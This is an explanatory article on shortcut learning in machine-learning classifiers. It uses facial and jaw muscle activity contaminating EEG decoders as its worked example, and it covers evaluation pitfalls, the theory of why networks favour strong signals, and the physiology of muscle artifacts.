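# Shortcut learning in classifiers, with muscle activity in EEG decoders as the worked example

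## What a shortcut is and what an EEG decoder does

A machine-learning classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new inputs. Shortcut learning is a failure in which a classifier meant to detect one thing learns to detect something else that usually accompanies it. The classifier scores well until the two stop occurring together. Classifiers trained on electroencephalography (EEG), the recording of voltages on the scalp, are especially prone to this. Researchers use EEG to record the brain's electrical activity, but the electrodes also pick up electrical activity from muscles in the face, jaw and neck.

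Suppose a person wearing a consumer EEG headset wants to move a cube on a screen by thinking "push". In the training routine described in *Mental Commands*, a guide from the headset maker Emotiv, the software first records a neutral state, then records for eight seconds while the user imagines the command's effect. The user concentrates hard and, without noticing, tightens the jaw on every attempt. The "push" recordings now differ from the neutral ones in both the thought and the jaw tension, and either difference fits the labels equally well. Jaw tension is easier to detect, so the software learns to detect it, and after a few rounds the cube moves on command.

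This user is invented, but Emotiv acknowledges on its support pages that a user can train facial muscle activity into the classifier: "Mental Commands works on what you use for training." The company deliberately allowed a small muscle component so that novices would be more likely to succeed on their first try. It says nearly all users soon stop relying on muscle activity because pure brain signals are more reliable. As proof that brain signals play a part, it says the system works for completely locked-in people, who have no muscle activity. Emotiv cites no data for this. Even if it is true, it shows only that the software can detect a brain signal when there is no muscle activity, not which signal it uses in people who can move their facial muscles. Muscle activity alone can certainly carry commands through such a headset. In *Steering a Tractor by Means of an EMG-Based Human-Machine Interface*,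 Gomez-Gil, San-Jose-Gonzalez and colleagues steered a farm tractor with an Emotiv EPOC and four trained muscle events, one of which was looking right with the jaw open.

The jaw in this example is a confound, a variable that varies with the label in the data and so can stand in for the target. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, puts the condition in symbols. An attribute *a* is spuriously correlated with a label *y* if, in the training data,

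P(Y = *y* | A = *a*) ≠ P(Y = *y*),

which means that knowing the attribute changes the odds of the label. If half of all recordings are "push" recordings, but nine in ten of those with a tight jaw are, the jaw meets the condition. The trained model may rely on only some of the attributes that meet it. So a confound is a fact about the data, while a shortcut is a fact about the model: a decision rule that works on data like the training data but relies on something other than the intended target, and fails when the two come apart. Evidence that participants moved their jaws is therefore not yet evidence that a classifier used the movement.

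An artifact is any part of an EEG recording that does not come from the brain, such as muscle activity, eye movement or mains hum. Artifacts are not always confounds. Hum that is equally loud in "push" and neutral recordings makes them harder to classify, but a decoder cannot use it to tell them apart.

People decide what counts as the intended target. A gamer may not care whether the jaw moves the cube, but a paralysed patient who buys the headset to communicate will care a great deal. Definitions of "shortcut" also vary. Steinmann and colleagues (2024), quoted in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), use the word whenever a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation, whether or not anything fails later. The 2025 paper describes a graph-search puzzle in which a shortcut does harm even on ordinary test data, because it absorbs the training signal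 from which the model would have learned the real task. The narrower definition fits EEG better, since the worry there is a classifier that passes its tests.

### Four kinds of decision rule

The narrower definition comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* by Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), who sort decision rules by the data on which the rules work. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance on pictures that broke it, because it had learned to classify by position. A rule based on shape, which most people would have wanted, would have fitted the training pictures just as well, and so would a rule based on the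 number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller.

New pictures with the old layout make up an in-distribution test, a test on fresh examples gathered in the same way as the training data. Pictures with a changed layout make up an out-of-distribution test, which uses examples gathered under changed conditions, ideally ones that break the link between confound and label. Applied to both the toy task and the headset, the scheme looks like this:

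| Kind of rule | Training data | In-distribution test | Out-of-distribution test | Stars and moons | Headset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-solution | fails | fails | fails | "star" if any pixel is white | "push" if any electrode registers a voltage |
| Overfitting solution | works | fails | fails | a memorised list of the training pictures | a match to the exact training recordings |
| Shortcut | works | works | fails | position | jaw tension |
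| Intended solution | works | works | works | shape | brain activity that goes with the imagined push |

In-distribution tests alone cannot distinguish the last two rows. For the headset, an out-of-distribution test could simply ask the user to imagine the push with a slack jaw, and then to clench while thinking of nothing in particular. The "works" at the bottom right is an ideal, because a decoder that does use brain activity can also lose accuracy under new conditions. Electrodes shift between sessions and brain rhythms change with fatigue, so a good test changes as little as possible besides the suspected confound.

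Whether a classifier can learn a particular shortcut depends on its architecture as well as its data. Geirhos and colleagues used a fully connected network, in which every pixel position has its own weights. They note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, could not have taken the position shortcut.

Animals take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a complex maze by subtle differences in wall colour, although the rat retina supports crude colour vision at best. The rats were smelling the paint, and when the experimenters controlled for smell, the apparent colour vision disappeared. The story is an anecdote, not a published experiment. The psychologist Nicholas Rawlins told it to one of the paper's authors in the early 1990s, and it was confirmed by email in 2019. Its logic is still sound, because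 the rats' score in the maze was real and the experimenters were wrong only about which ability produced it.

### From scalp voltage to label

When many nerve cells near the surface of the brain are active together, a small part of the voltage they produce reaches the scalp. An electrode there measures the difference in voltage between its own position and a reference electrode. These differences range from 10 to 100 microvolts (millionths of a volt), according to *Consumer-grade EEG devices* (Maskeliunas et al., 2016). The Emotiv EPOC, one of the two headsets tested in that paper, has 14 electrodes and two references and delivers 128 readings a second from each electrode. Laboratory caps often have 64 or 128 electrodes.

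The trace looks like an irregular wave, and researchers mostly describe it by its power, or strength, at different frequencies. They divide the frequencies into bands: delta (0.5 to 4 cycles per second, or hertz), theta (4 to 8 Hz), alpha (8 to 13 Hz), beta (13 to 30 Hz) and gamma (above 30 Hz). Alpha is prominent when a person is awake and relaxed. A rhythm in the same range over the sensorimotor cortex, which governs movement and touch, is called mu. In *How large an effect would we have seen?*, Adeika and Osuagwu (2026) expect the brain's part in speech movements to appear as a drop in mu and beta power over the sensorimotor cortex.

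Electromyography (EMG) is the recording of the electrical activity of muscles, and the abbreviation also stands for the activity itself. At the scalp, this activity is often brief and spread over a broad range of frequencies. It overlaps with brain activity in both frequency and location, as *A Proof-of-Concept Study of Weakly Supervised Labeling of Fine-Grained EEG Components* (2026) describes. During speech, it is far larger than the signal from the cortex.

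A decoder is a classifier that maps a stretch of EEG to a label such as a word, a movement or a mental state. In *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning*, Aggul (2026) describes a typical method, used here to distinguish children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), or adults with Parkinson's disease, from people without the diagnosis. He cuts each recording into two-second windows. With 18 electrodes and 128 readings a second, each window is a table of 256 by 18 numbers. For each electrode, he computes ten power values (the absolute and relative power in each of the five bands) and four simple measures of amplitude, which gives 14 features per electrode and 252 per window. A random forest then uses these features to label the window by a vote among 300 decision trees.

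Adeika and Osuagwu use a still simpler decoder for speech. It takes the logarithm of the average power for each electrode and band, puts all these features on a common scale and feeds them to a logistic regression. With two classes and features x₁ to xₙ, the calculation is

s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,  P("push") = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ).

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to match the probabilities to the labels as closely as possible, subject to a penalty on large weights. Neural networks such as EEGNet, a compact convolutional network, learn their own filters from the voltages instead of using hand-made features.

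These methods receive no information about where a voltage came from. If gamma power at the temples goes up whenever the label is "push", the weight on that feature grows by the same amount whether the cortex or the jaw muscle produced the power.

### How researchers score a decoder

The usual score is accuracy, the share of test trials that the decoder labels correctly. Researchers compare it with the chance level, the accuracy of blind guessing, which is 50% for two equally frequent classes and 25% for four. Those figures are exact only for an unlimited number of trials. A decoder that guesses on 40 two-class trials will score at least 65% about one time in 25. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers* summarises Combrisson and Jerbi's (2015) finding that classifiers can reach 70% on small two-class datasets with uninformative labels. Careful studies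 therefore set a threshold above 50%. The EEG study *Stress diminishes outcome but enhances response representations during instrumental learning* set it at 60.1% for telling objects from scenes and 63.6% for telling blue symbols from red ones.

Researchers must also test a decoder on trials it did not train on. Because EEG trials are scarce, they usually use cross-validation rather than one fixed test set. In five-fold cross-validation, they divide the trials into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on each part once. If all the trials come from one person, the average score estimates how well the decoder will do on more trials from that person, recorded in the same way. In leave-one-subject-out cross-validation, which is a harder test, they train on all participants but one and test on the one left out. Adeika and Osuagwu report both.

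Leave-one-subject-out evaluation removes any advantage from recognising individuals, but it does little against a confound that people share. Most people move their lips in much the same way when they say "up", so a shortcut based on lip muscle activity can still work on someone the decoder wasn't trained on.

### What a high score leaves open

*Decoding Neural Responses to Motion-in-Depth Using EEG* points out that decoding rises above chance only if the classes produce patterns at the scalp that differ consistently. Once luck and faulty data splits have been ruled out, a high score shows only that some signal in the recording predicts the label.

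An above-chance score on a brain-computer interface does not show whether the user is steering with brain activity or muscle activity. McFarland, Sarnacki and colleagues (2004), in *Brain-computer interface (BCI) operation*, followed seven people through their first ten sessions of learning to move a cursor up or down by changing the strength of their mu or beta rhythm. In the first session, all seven beat the chance level of 50%. Users D and G both scored 68%, and user F scored 78%. The researchers then checked at which electrodes and frequencies the signal followed the target's position. In the three best users, this correlation was concentrated over the sensorimotor cortex. In users F and G it was diffuse, and in G it was no stronger over the sensorimotor cortex than at the forehead, a pattern typical of facial muscles. F and G had apparently steered with muscle activity. By the tenth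 session their scores had fallen to 58% and 48%, and they never gained control through brain activity. User D also showed early muscle activity, but mostly on trials he missed, and he went on to reach 96% with a clear brain signal.

The study doesn't show how common such cases are, because the researchers picked two of the seven from many users as illustrations. The software's rule was nearly fixed in advance, so the people, rather than the software, found the easier route. With a headset that retrains on its user, both the person and the software can gradually come to rely on muscle activity.

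Imagined speech is harder to check because it produces nothing observable to compare with the decoder's output. Researchers therefore often run a positive control, a condition in which the decoder should succeed, and usually choose speech aloud. Adeika and Osuagwu object that success in this condition supports the method only if the signal comes from the cortex, and that speaking also activates the facial muscles. One remedy is to train an artifact-only decoder on signals that should contain little brain activity, such as those from electrodes beside the lips, and measure how well it performs the task.

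Overfitting and data leakage also produce scores that do not hold up, but the standard remedies for them do not remove shortcuts. An overfitted decoder has fitted accidents of its training trials, so its accuracy drops on new trials of the same kind. Ordinary cross-validation exposes this. Data leakage is a fault in the test itself. Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, define it as the presence of information about the test set in the training set. In EEG, it commonly arises when researchers cut each person's recording into short segments and assign the segments at random to the training and test sets. Segments from one person resemble each other, so a decoder can identify the person and output the diagnosis it learned for them. Brookshire and colleagues examined 63 papers that used deep learning on EEG to identify disorders,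 and most had split the data by segment.

Aggul measured the effect by testing one decoder with two ways of splitting the data. When he assigned windows to training and testing at random, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) was 95.6% for ADHD and 92.0% for Parkinson's disease. When he kept all of each participant's data in either training or testing, it fell to 61.0% and 56.2%. The ADHD figure is rough, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across the eight test groups, but the drop was 34.6 points.

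The distinction between leakage and shortcuts is not sharp. Brookshire and colleagues count as leakage a case from a data-mining competition on breast cancer, in which patients' ID numbers predicted the disease, perhaps because the organisers had merged records from several institutions. But splitting the data cleanly by patient would not have helped, because the ID numbers predicted the disease in both the training and test sets. By the definitions above, the ID number was a confound, and a model that used it had taken a shortcut. Similarly, the user clenches their jaw in both the training and test trials, so a decoder that relies on jaw activity will pass the test however carefully the researcher separates the trials.

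## Theory: why classifiers prefer the signal that is easier to detect

A decoder may rely on muscle activity because that activity is the better predictor of the label, in which case any sound training method will use it. But training can also favour a strong or simple signal when another signal in the same recording predicts the label equally well, and that needs a separate explanation.

### When relying on muscle activity is the best rule

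Let the label y be +1 for "push" and −1 for neutral, each on half of the trials. On every trial the decoder receives two numbers, a brain feature b and a muscle feature m. Both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and once the label is known they vary independently:

b ~ N(0.25y, 1),  m ~ N(y, 1).

The class means of the muscle feature lie four times as far apart as those of the brain feature. The best possible rule therefore gives muscle four times the weight of brain and classifies by the sign of 0.25b + m. A logistic regression with plenty of data learns the same rule, because the log odds of "push" are exactly 0.5b + 2m. Its heavier weight on muscle is not a training error.

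The brain feature alone gives an accuracy of Φ(0.25) = 59.9%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the muscle feature alone gives Φ(1) = 84.1%. Together they give Φ(√(0.25² + 1²)) = 84.9%, so adding the brain feature raises accuracy by less than 1 point. On a test of 1,000 trials, the standard error of the accuracy is about 1.1 points, so we can't tell from the score whether the decoder uses the brain feature at all.

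The rules come apart when the muscle feature changes at test time:

| Muscle feature at test | Brain-only rule | Muscle-only rule | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training, N(y, 1) | 59.9% | 84.1% | 84.9% |
| Unrelated to the label, N(0, 1) | 59.9% | 50.0% | 52.4% |
| Constant at −1 | 59.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Reversed, N(−y, 1) | 59.9% | 15.9% | 18.2% |

When the muscle feature turns into noise, the combined rule still includes the brain feature but does worse than the brain-only rule, because the large weight on m adds noise that is much larger than 0.25b.

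The constant case resembles paralysis if −1 is the class in which the muscles were relaxed. The combined rule then outputs "push" (+1) only when b exceeds 4, which happens on about one "push" trial in 11,000, so accuracy falls to chance. But the score, 0.25b − 1, still ranks the trials by their brain feature, and moving the threshold from 0 to −1 would bring accuracy back to 59.9%. Chance accuracy in such a test therefore doesn't prove that a decoder makes no use of the brain signal.

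### Why a tenfold amplitude means a hundredfold speed

Now suppose the brain feature predicts the label just as well as the muscle feature but is weaker. Most decoders learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss, a measure of error. Suppose also that the model is linear, with weights w_b and w_m that start at zero, and has two noiseless features, x_b = a_b·y for the brain and x_m = a_m·y for muscle, where y is the label. Both features predict y perfectly and differ only in their amplitudes, a_b and a_m. The model's output is f = w_b·x_b + w_m·x_m, and the loss is the squared error ½(y − f)².

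One step at learning rate η changes the weight w_i by η·x_i·(y − f). The feature's contribution to the output is w_i·x_i, so the contribution changes by

η·x_i²·(y − f) = η·a_i²·(y − f).

A feature's amplitude affects its contribution to the output twice, because a larger input produces a larger change in the weight and the weight then multiplies that larger input. If the muscle feature has ten times the amplitude of the brain feature, its contribution grows a hundred times as fast. The same remaining error drives both weight updates, so the ratio stays at 100 to 1. When the error reaches zero, the muscle feature supplies 100/101 of the output, or about 99%, and the brain feature supplies about 1%.

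*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) gives the more general form using the neural tangent kernel, which approximates a very wide network as a linear model with fixed features. Under squared loss, the error along pattern i shrinks as e^(−ηλ_i·t), where η is the learning rate, t is training time, and the eigenvalue λ_i measures how strongly the network responds to that pattern. In a linear model, λ grows with the square of the pattern's amplitude. By the time a pattern with λ = 100 has lost 99% of its error, a pattern with λ = 1 has lost less than 5%.

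Real features are noisy. If each has its own noise, a linear model has one best setting of the weights and will eventually reach it, whatever the features' amplitudes. In practice, people stop training early or penalize large weights, so amplitude still affects the result. A brain feature with a tenth of the amplitude needs ten times the weight to contribute as much, and a penalty on squared weights is a hundred times larger for that weight.

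In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) worked out how such a penalty affects linear regression. In their model, the label depends only on a core feature, such as the boat in a picture, and the blue background accompanies it. To measure reliance on the background, they replaced the core feature with an unrelated one but kept the background, then computed how far the output still varied with the original label. With many more examples than input dimensions, this reliance was close to zero until a penalty was added. They also proved that the penalty with the lowest error on ordinary test data lies in a range where reliance on the background is positive and increases with the penalty. Tuning the penalty by cross-validation therefore tends to select a model that relies partly on the confound. Removing the penalty would not stop the decoder in the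 table from using muscle activity, because there the muscle feature carries information about the label that the brain feature lacks.

Putting all the inputs on a common scale, as Adeika and Osuagwu do, corrects the difference in strength between brain and muscle signals if they arrive in separate channels, but an electrode records a mixture, x = a_b·b + a_m·m. Dividing the channel by its standard deviation s gives (a_b/s)·b + (a_m/s)·m, so muscle is still ten times as strong as brain. Muscle can also dominate band power. If a band contains 1 unit of brain power and 100 units of muscle power, a 20% drop in brain power lowers the natural logarithm of the total by 0.002, while a 20% drop in muscle power lowers it by 0.22. Only a method that combines channels or separates frequencies can change the ratio, and only to the extent that brain and muscle activity differ in location or frequency.

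### Predictivity and availability

A strong signal can also be less reliable than a weak one. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, a 2026 paper, combines strength and reliability in a single condition for a linear model. (*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) calls it the simplicity bias condition.) If the core feature always matches the label and has strength β_c, while the spurious feature has strength β_s and matches the label with probability α, the model learns the spurious feature first when

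β_s(2α − 1) > β_c.

These are the sizes of the first update training makes to the two weights. A confound that matches the label 90% of the time needs to be only 1.25 times as strong as a feature that always matches it to meet the condition.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) reports the fullest experiments on this trade-off. It defines a feature's predictivity as the probability that its sign matches the label, and its availability as how easily a model can extract it from the input. Each example starts from two hidden numbers, a core feature and a shortcut feature, which are normally distributed like b and m above, except that their noise is correlated. The researchers multiplied each number by an amplitude, spread it over 100 input values in a random direction, and added the two results. Every input value was therefore a mixture of both features,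 just as an electrode records a mixture of brain and muscle activity.

They trained networks on 3,200 examples and tested them on 900 others, spaced evenly over the possible combinations of the two features. Even the best possible rule relies on the shortcut to some extent, so they subtracted its reliance from the network's. The difference, which they call shortcut bias, can range from −1 to 1.

The core feature always had a predictivity of 0.9. When the shortcut was equally predictive, networks relied more on whichever feature had the larger amplitude. They also relied on a less predictive shortcut when its amplitude was high enough, and one such network had a bias of 0.53. With an amplitude ratio of 64 and a shortcut predictivity of 0.85, the bias grew with the number of layers. It was also larger in networks with nonlinear units than in purely linear ones.

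Hermann and colleagues repeated the test with pictures of a circle and a square, whose colours carried the two features and whose sizes set the features' amplitudes. ResNet-18, a standard image network, tended to rely on the larger shape's colour even when it was less predictive. In Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs on land or water backgrounds, networks relied on the background more than its predictive value justified. They classified birds on mismatched backgrounds more accurately when the researchers shrank the background or removed its colour.

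The paper also contains a proof for wide networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through and set negative ones to zero. Write a for a feature's amplitude and μ for the distance of its class means from zero, so that its predictivity is Φ(μ). The network is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 when

a₁²μ₁² > a₂²μ₂².

In the two-feature example, μ is 0.25 for brain and 1 for muscle. The condition therefore favours muscle at equal amplitude, and would favour brain only if the brain feature had more than four times the muscle feature's amplitude. During speech and jaw clenching, the muscle feature has the larger amplitude. The proof assumes very little spread within each class and replaces the network's exact response with a polynomial, so it predicts which feature the network will favour but not how strongly.

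In the same analysis, linear networks have no bias towards the more available feature, and in the experiments they had little. This is compatible with the amplitude argument because, in these data, the classes overlap and each feature has its own noise. A linear model therefore has one best setting of its weights, and amplitude affects only how long training takes to reach it.

### Simplicity bias

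Features can also differ in the shape of the boundary that separates the classes. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces its decision boundary needs. A feature that is positive for one class and negative for the other needs one piece. If the classes alternate along an axis in five bands, called slabs, the boundary needs four pieces.

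The researchers trained networks on data with 50 features, one linear and the rest five-slab. Each feature alone predicted the label perfectly. To find out which features a network used, they shuffled a feature's values across examples so that it no longer carried information about the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced performance to chance, but shuffling all the slab features at once made no difference. The result was the same with 249 complex features and one simple feature. The networks could learn the slab features, since they reached 100% accuracy when the researchers removed the linear one.

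Shah and colleagues got the same result with pictures. They stacked a handwritten 0 on a photograph of a car and a handwritten 1 on a photograph of a truck. Four deep networks classified the pairs by the digit alone, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs.

In one experiment, the researchers added noise to the simple linear feature so that it could give at most 95% accuracy, but left the seven-slab features perfectly predictive. Six networks of different widths and depths scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new data, and their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the noisy linear feature. Relying on that feature lowered the networks' accuracy on an ordinary test by about five points, whereas a shortcut usually does no harm there.

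Simplicity in this sense can't explain every muscle shortcut. A decoder that receives log power can detect a clenched jaw from a rise in gamma power and an imagined movement from a fall in mu power, and each needs only a single threshold. If the decoder relies on the jaw signal, the reason is more likely that signal's amplitude or how well it predicts the label. Simplicity matters more when only the brain signal depends on how several channels or time points relate to each other.

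### Gradient starvation and wide margins

Most classifiers minimize cross-entropy (log loss) rather than squared error. For a trial with label y and output f, the margin is u = y·f, which is large when the decoder is confident and right. The loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵘ), and the trial's influence on the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + eᵘ). That factor is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.0067 at a margin of 5. Once the decoder uses jaw tension to classify a trial with a margin of 5, the trial's influence on every weight, including those for brain features, is about 75 times smaller than at a margin of 0.

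Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) call this effect gradient starvation in their paper of that name. Formally, feature i starves feature j if making i stronger reduces the trained network's response to j. They proved that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength in a binary task, again under the kernel approximation. They also trained a network with 500 hidden units on two curved clusters of points. When they shifted the points slightly, opening a narrow gap that a straight line could pass through, the network no longer used the vertical axis.

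Their best-known test, Colored MNIST, is weaker evidence of starvation than it looks. A network must sort handwritten digits into low and high. In the training data, colour matches the label on 90% of the examples in one half and 80% in the other. Shape can predict the label on only 75%, because the designers flipped a quarter of the labels. In the test data, colour matches on 10%. A standard network scored 23.7% on the test, against 73.0% for one trained on grey digits. But colour is the better predictor in training, so the best rule there follows colour whenever colour and shape disagree. A network that learned this rule would score 10% on the test even without starvation.

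Their experiment with CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, isolates the effect better because hair color determines the label, "blond" or "dark". A standard network classified 94.6% of all the pictures correctly, but only 40.4% of those showing blond men, who appeared in 1,387 of the 162,000 training pictures. Changing the loss function raised accuracy on blond men to 83.2%, so the pictures contained enough information to classify them.

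Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, showed that even logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, can learn a shortcut. Each of their examples had 300 inputs. One was the label itself, another was a shortcut that matched the label 90% of the time and had ten times the amplitude, and the other 298 were noise. After training on 1,000 examples, the model classified all of them correctly. Its accuracy was below 40% on new examples where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time, even after 50,000 passes through the training data.

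Puli and colleagues argue that classifiers prefer the shortcut because of the weights that training with log loss favours. When a linear rule can separate the training classes completely, gradient descent approaches the max-margin solution, which is the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. A weight of 1 on the perfect feature would achieve this, but a weight of only 0.1 on the shortcut is enough for nine-tenths of the examples, and the model can fit the remaining hundred or so by memorising their noise. Puli and colleagues proved that, with a strong enough shortcut and enough noise inputs, a combination of shortcut and noise has smaller total weight than any rule that relies mostly on the perfect feature. This can happen even with fewer inputs than examples.

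The max-margin result can apply even though no brain feature in EEG separates the classes perfectly. Aggul's decoder had 252 features per window. With that many features and at most 252 trials, some linear rule can separate almost any assignment of labels. Unpenalised logistic regression then converges towards the max-margin solution, which favours high-amplitude features because they need smaller weights.

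### Where the accounts disagree

Puli and colleagues object that simplicity bias describes the start of training but doesn't explain why a network fails to learn the better feature later, or why their model relied on one linear feature rather than another. They also show that an assumption behind the theory of gradient starvation fails in their linear task. The remedy that Pezeshki and colleagues derived from the theory still works there, and Puli and colleagues say it works because it evens out the margins.

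Lim and colleagues argue that wide margins are not the only major cause. In their analysis, linear models trained with squared loss still relied on the shortcut, even though squared loss does not reward ever larger margins. They consider data in clusters, where the large clusters contain the shortcut and the small ones contain the exceptions. The features of the large clusters have more influence on the trained model if the examples within a cluster vary, but cluster size makes no difference if they hardly vary. As the penalty on its output grows stronger, a cross-entropy model converges on the squared-loss solution, which still relies on the shortcut.

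Much of this dispute arises because the two sides assume different data. In the linear task of Puli and colleagues, one input equals the label, so a linear model trained with unpenalised squared loss on more examples than inputs uses only that input and ignores the shortcut. Lim and colleagues assume scattered clusters whose labels no linear model can fit exactly, which is closer to EEG. Equalising the margins should therefore help less with an EEG decoder than it did in the linear task.

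Lim and colleagues also tested whether availability explains shortcuts in a pretrained ResNet-18. They measured availability by how closely labels match the patterns that the network learns fastest. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the shortcut labels had higher availability than the true labels. But they had found those shortcut labels by hand, by looking at the network's predictions. They also report that the measure can miss a shortcut if the true label is tied to a stronger shortcut.

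The training algorithm also affects which features a classifier learns. Earlier work held that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes each step on a small batch of examples, relies on spurious features more than newer algorithms do. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared SGD with one of these, Muon, on handwritten digits with an added pixel that revealed the label. SGD concentrated on the dominant feature, while Muon learned both at once. SGD did better when the pixel was faint and the digit was dominant, and Muon did better when the pixel was bright enough to be dominant.

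### Longer training and more data

If a classifier learns the easy signal first, it might learn the other one with more training. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) examine this possibility in the most detail so far, in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. In their task, the label depends on whether two inputs have equal or opposite signs, so neither input predicts it alone. A third input matches the label except in a fraction λ of cases. They analysed a network with one hidden layer, without using the kernel approximation.

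At first the weights for both features grow exponentially at similar rates, but with d inputs the shortcut gets a head start of roughly √d. As the margins widen, the shortcut begins to suppress the other feature, much as gradient starvation predicts. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that if the exceptions are rare enough (λ far below 1/log d), accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary cases and 0% on exceptions. This happens even with roughly the amount of data that would let the network learn the real rule if there were no shortcut.

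With more exceptions, the real rule overtook the shortcut later in their simulations. In a simplified calculation for a single neuron, the real feature grows at the rate

R(λ) = 2λ(1 − λ)·log((1 − λ)/λ).

This gives 0.40 when one trial in ten is an exception and 0.09 when one in a hundred is, so the real feature grows less than a quarter as fast in the second case. For the headset user, the exceptions are the trials on which they imagine the push without clenching, so a user who clenches every time provides none.

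The shortcut also remained in the simulated networks after they had learned the real rule. Separate groups of neurons encoded the two features, as *Complexity Matters* (2024) had already found in experiments. A decoder can therefore learn a real brain signal and still rely on jaw muscle activity when the two point to different classes.

Longer training does not always make a classifier rely less on the easier signal. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that on a two-class Colored MNIST task, colour dominates early in training and shape later, but randomness in the data can keep colour dominant. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) proves that simplicity bias can become extreme as the loss approaches zero, and suggests that training to a very small loss may make it worse.

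The effect of more data depends on which feature predicts better. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) treats training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The length of that description is the number of bits needed to describe the model plus the number needed to correct its predictions. For a given model, only the corrections grow with the number of examples. If a robust model takes 10,000 bits more to describe than a shortcut but saves 0.1 bits of correction per example, it gives the shorter total description beyond 100,000 examples.

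More data therefore helps when the robust feature is the better predictor. Beyond some point, adding still more can do harm, because complicated cues to where each example came from then save more bits than they take to describe, and those cues may fail on data from elsewhere. In the two-feature example, the muscle feature is the better predictor from the start, so no amount of similar data would remove it. Once the muscle feature is known, the brain feature saves only about 0.02 bits per trial, or 20 bits over 1,000 trials. If describing the brain feature's role takes more than 20 bits, the shortest description of those trials leaves it out.

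### What theory cannot tell about a given decoder

All these results start from features that the researchers built into the data or could identify in advance. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that the field lacks a general and rigorous definition of a feature, which is why earlier studies used partly artificial datasets. In an EEG recording, brain and muscle signals are mixed together. Several of the theorems also contain constants that the proofs don't compute, so a researcher can't calculate from the number of trials and electrodes whether a particular decoder will take a shortcut.

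It is not settled whether the bias comes from the networks or from the data. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training, raises the possibility that networks learn whatever patterns occur most often, and that simple patterns are common in nature or in the way people collect data. For EEG, that would shift attention from the decoder's architecture to what participants do with their faces during the recording.

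A large muscle signal does not necessarily produce a shortcut. If it is the same in both classes, like mains hum, it does not help a decoder tell them apart. To apply the theory to a real headset, researchers need to know how much muscle activity its electrodes pick up and how closely that activity follows the label.

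## Physiological measurements: how much muscle activity a headset records

A muscle consists of motor units, each a single nerve cell and the muscle fibres it controls. When a unit fires, its fibres produce a brief voltage, which the surrounding tissue conducts to nearby electrodes. The frontalis in the forehead, which raises the eyebrows, and the temporalis at the temple, which helps close the jaw, both lie directly under the electrodes of an ordinary EEG cap.

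### Controlled contractions of the forehead and temple

Goncharova, McFarland and colleagues (2003), in *EMG contamination of EEG*, measured how far the activity of these two muscles spreads. They recorded 25 healthy adults from 64 places on the scalp and four on the face. To control the strength of each contraction, they showed participants a cursor that moved up and down with the muscle's electrical activity. Participants had to raise their eyebrows or clench their jaws just hard enough to hold the cursor in a box for two or three seconds. The researchers scaled the effort to each person, from 0% for relaxation to 100% for the strongest contraction that person could make. Most of their results come from contractions of 15%, which they describe as weak.

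At that strength, the forehead muscle's activity was greatest at 20 to 30 Hz over the front of the head. The temple muscle's activity was greatest at 40 to 80 Hz near the temples, with a smaller peak around 20 Hz. Muthukumaraswamy (2013), in *High-frequency brain activity and muscle artifacts in MEG/EEG*, reviewed similar measurements for other muscles of the head:

| Muscle | Function | Strongest frequencies |
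|---|---|---|
| Frontalis | raises the eyebrows | 20–30 Hz, or 30–40 Hz in an older study |
| Temporalis | closes the jaw | 40–80 Hz |
| Masseter | chewing | 50–60 Hz |
| Eye muscles | quick eye movements | about 65 Hz |
| Neck muscles | hold and turn the head | about 100 Hz |

Each muscle is active over a much wider range of frequencies than these peaks, and the forehead muscle's peak lies inside the beta band. A low-pass filter that removed everything above 30 Hz would leave most of that peak in place, although Maskeliunas et al. list low-pass filters as a remedy for muscle artifacts.

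The muscle signal weakened and its peaks flattened towards the top of the head. Goncharova and colleagues could still detect a 15% contraction near the vertex, the highest point of the scalp, at frequencies above 12 Hz in the group average and above 8 Hz in some people. Clenching the jaw also raised power at C3 and C4, the standard electrode positions over the sensorimotor cortex. Brain-computer interfaces that use mu or beta rhythms rely on these same positions and frequencies.

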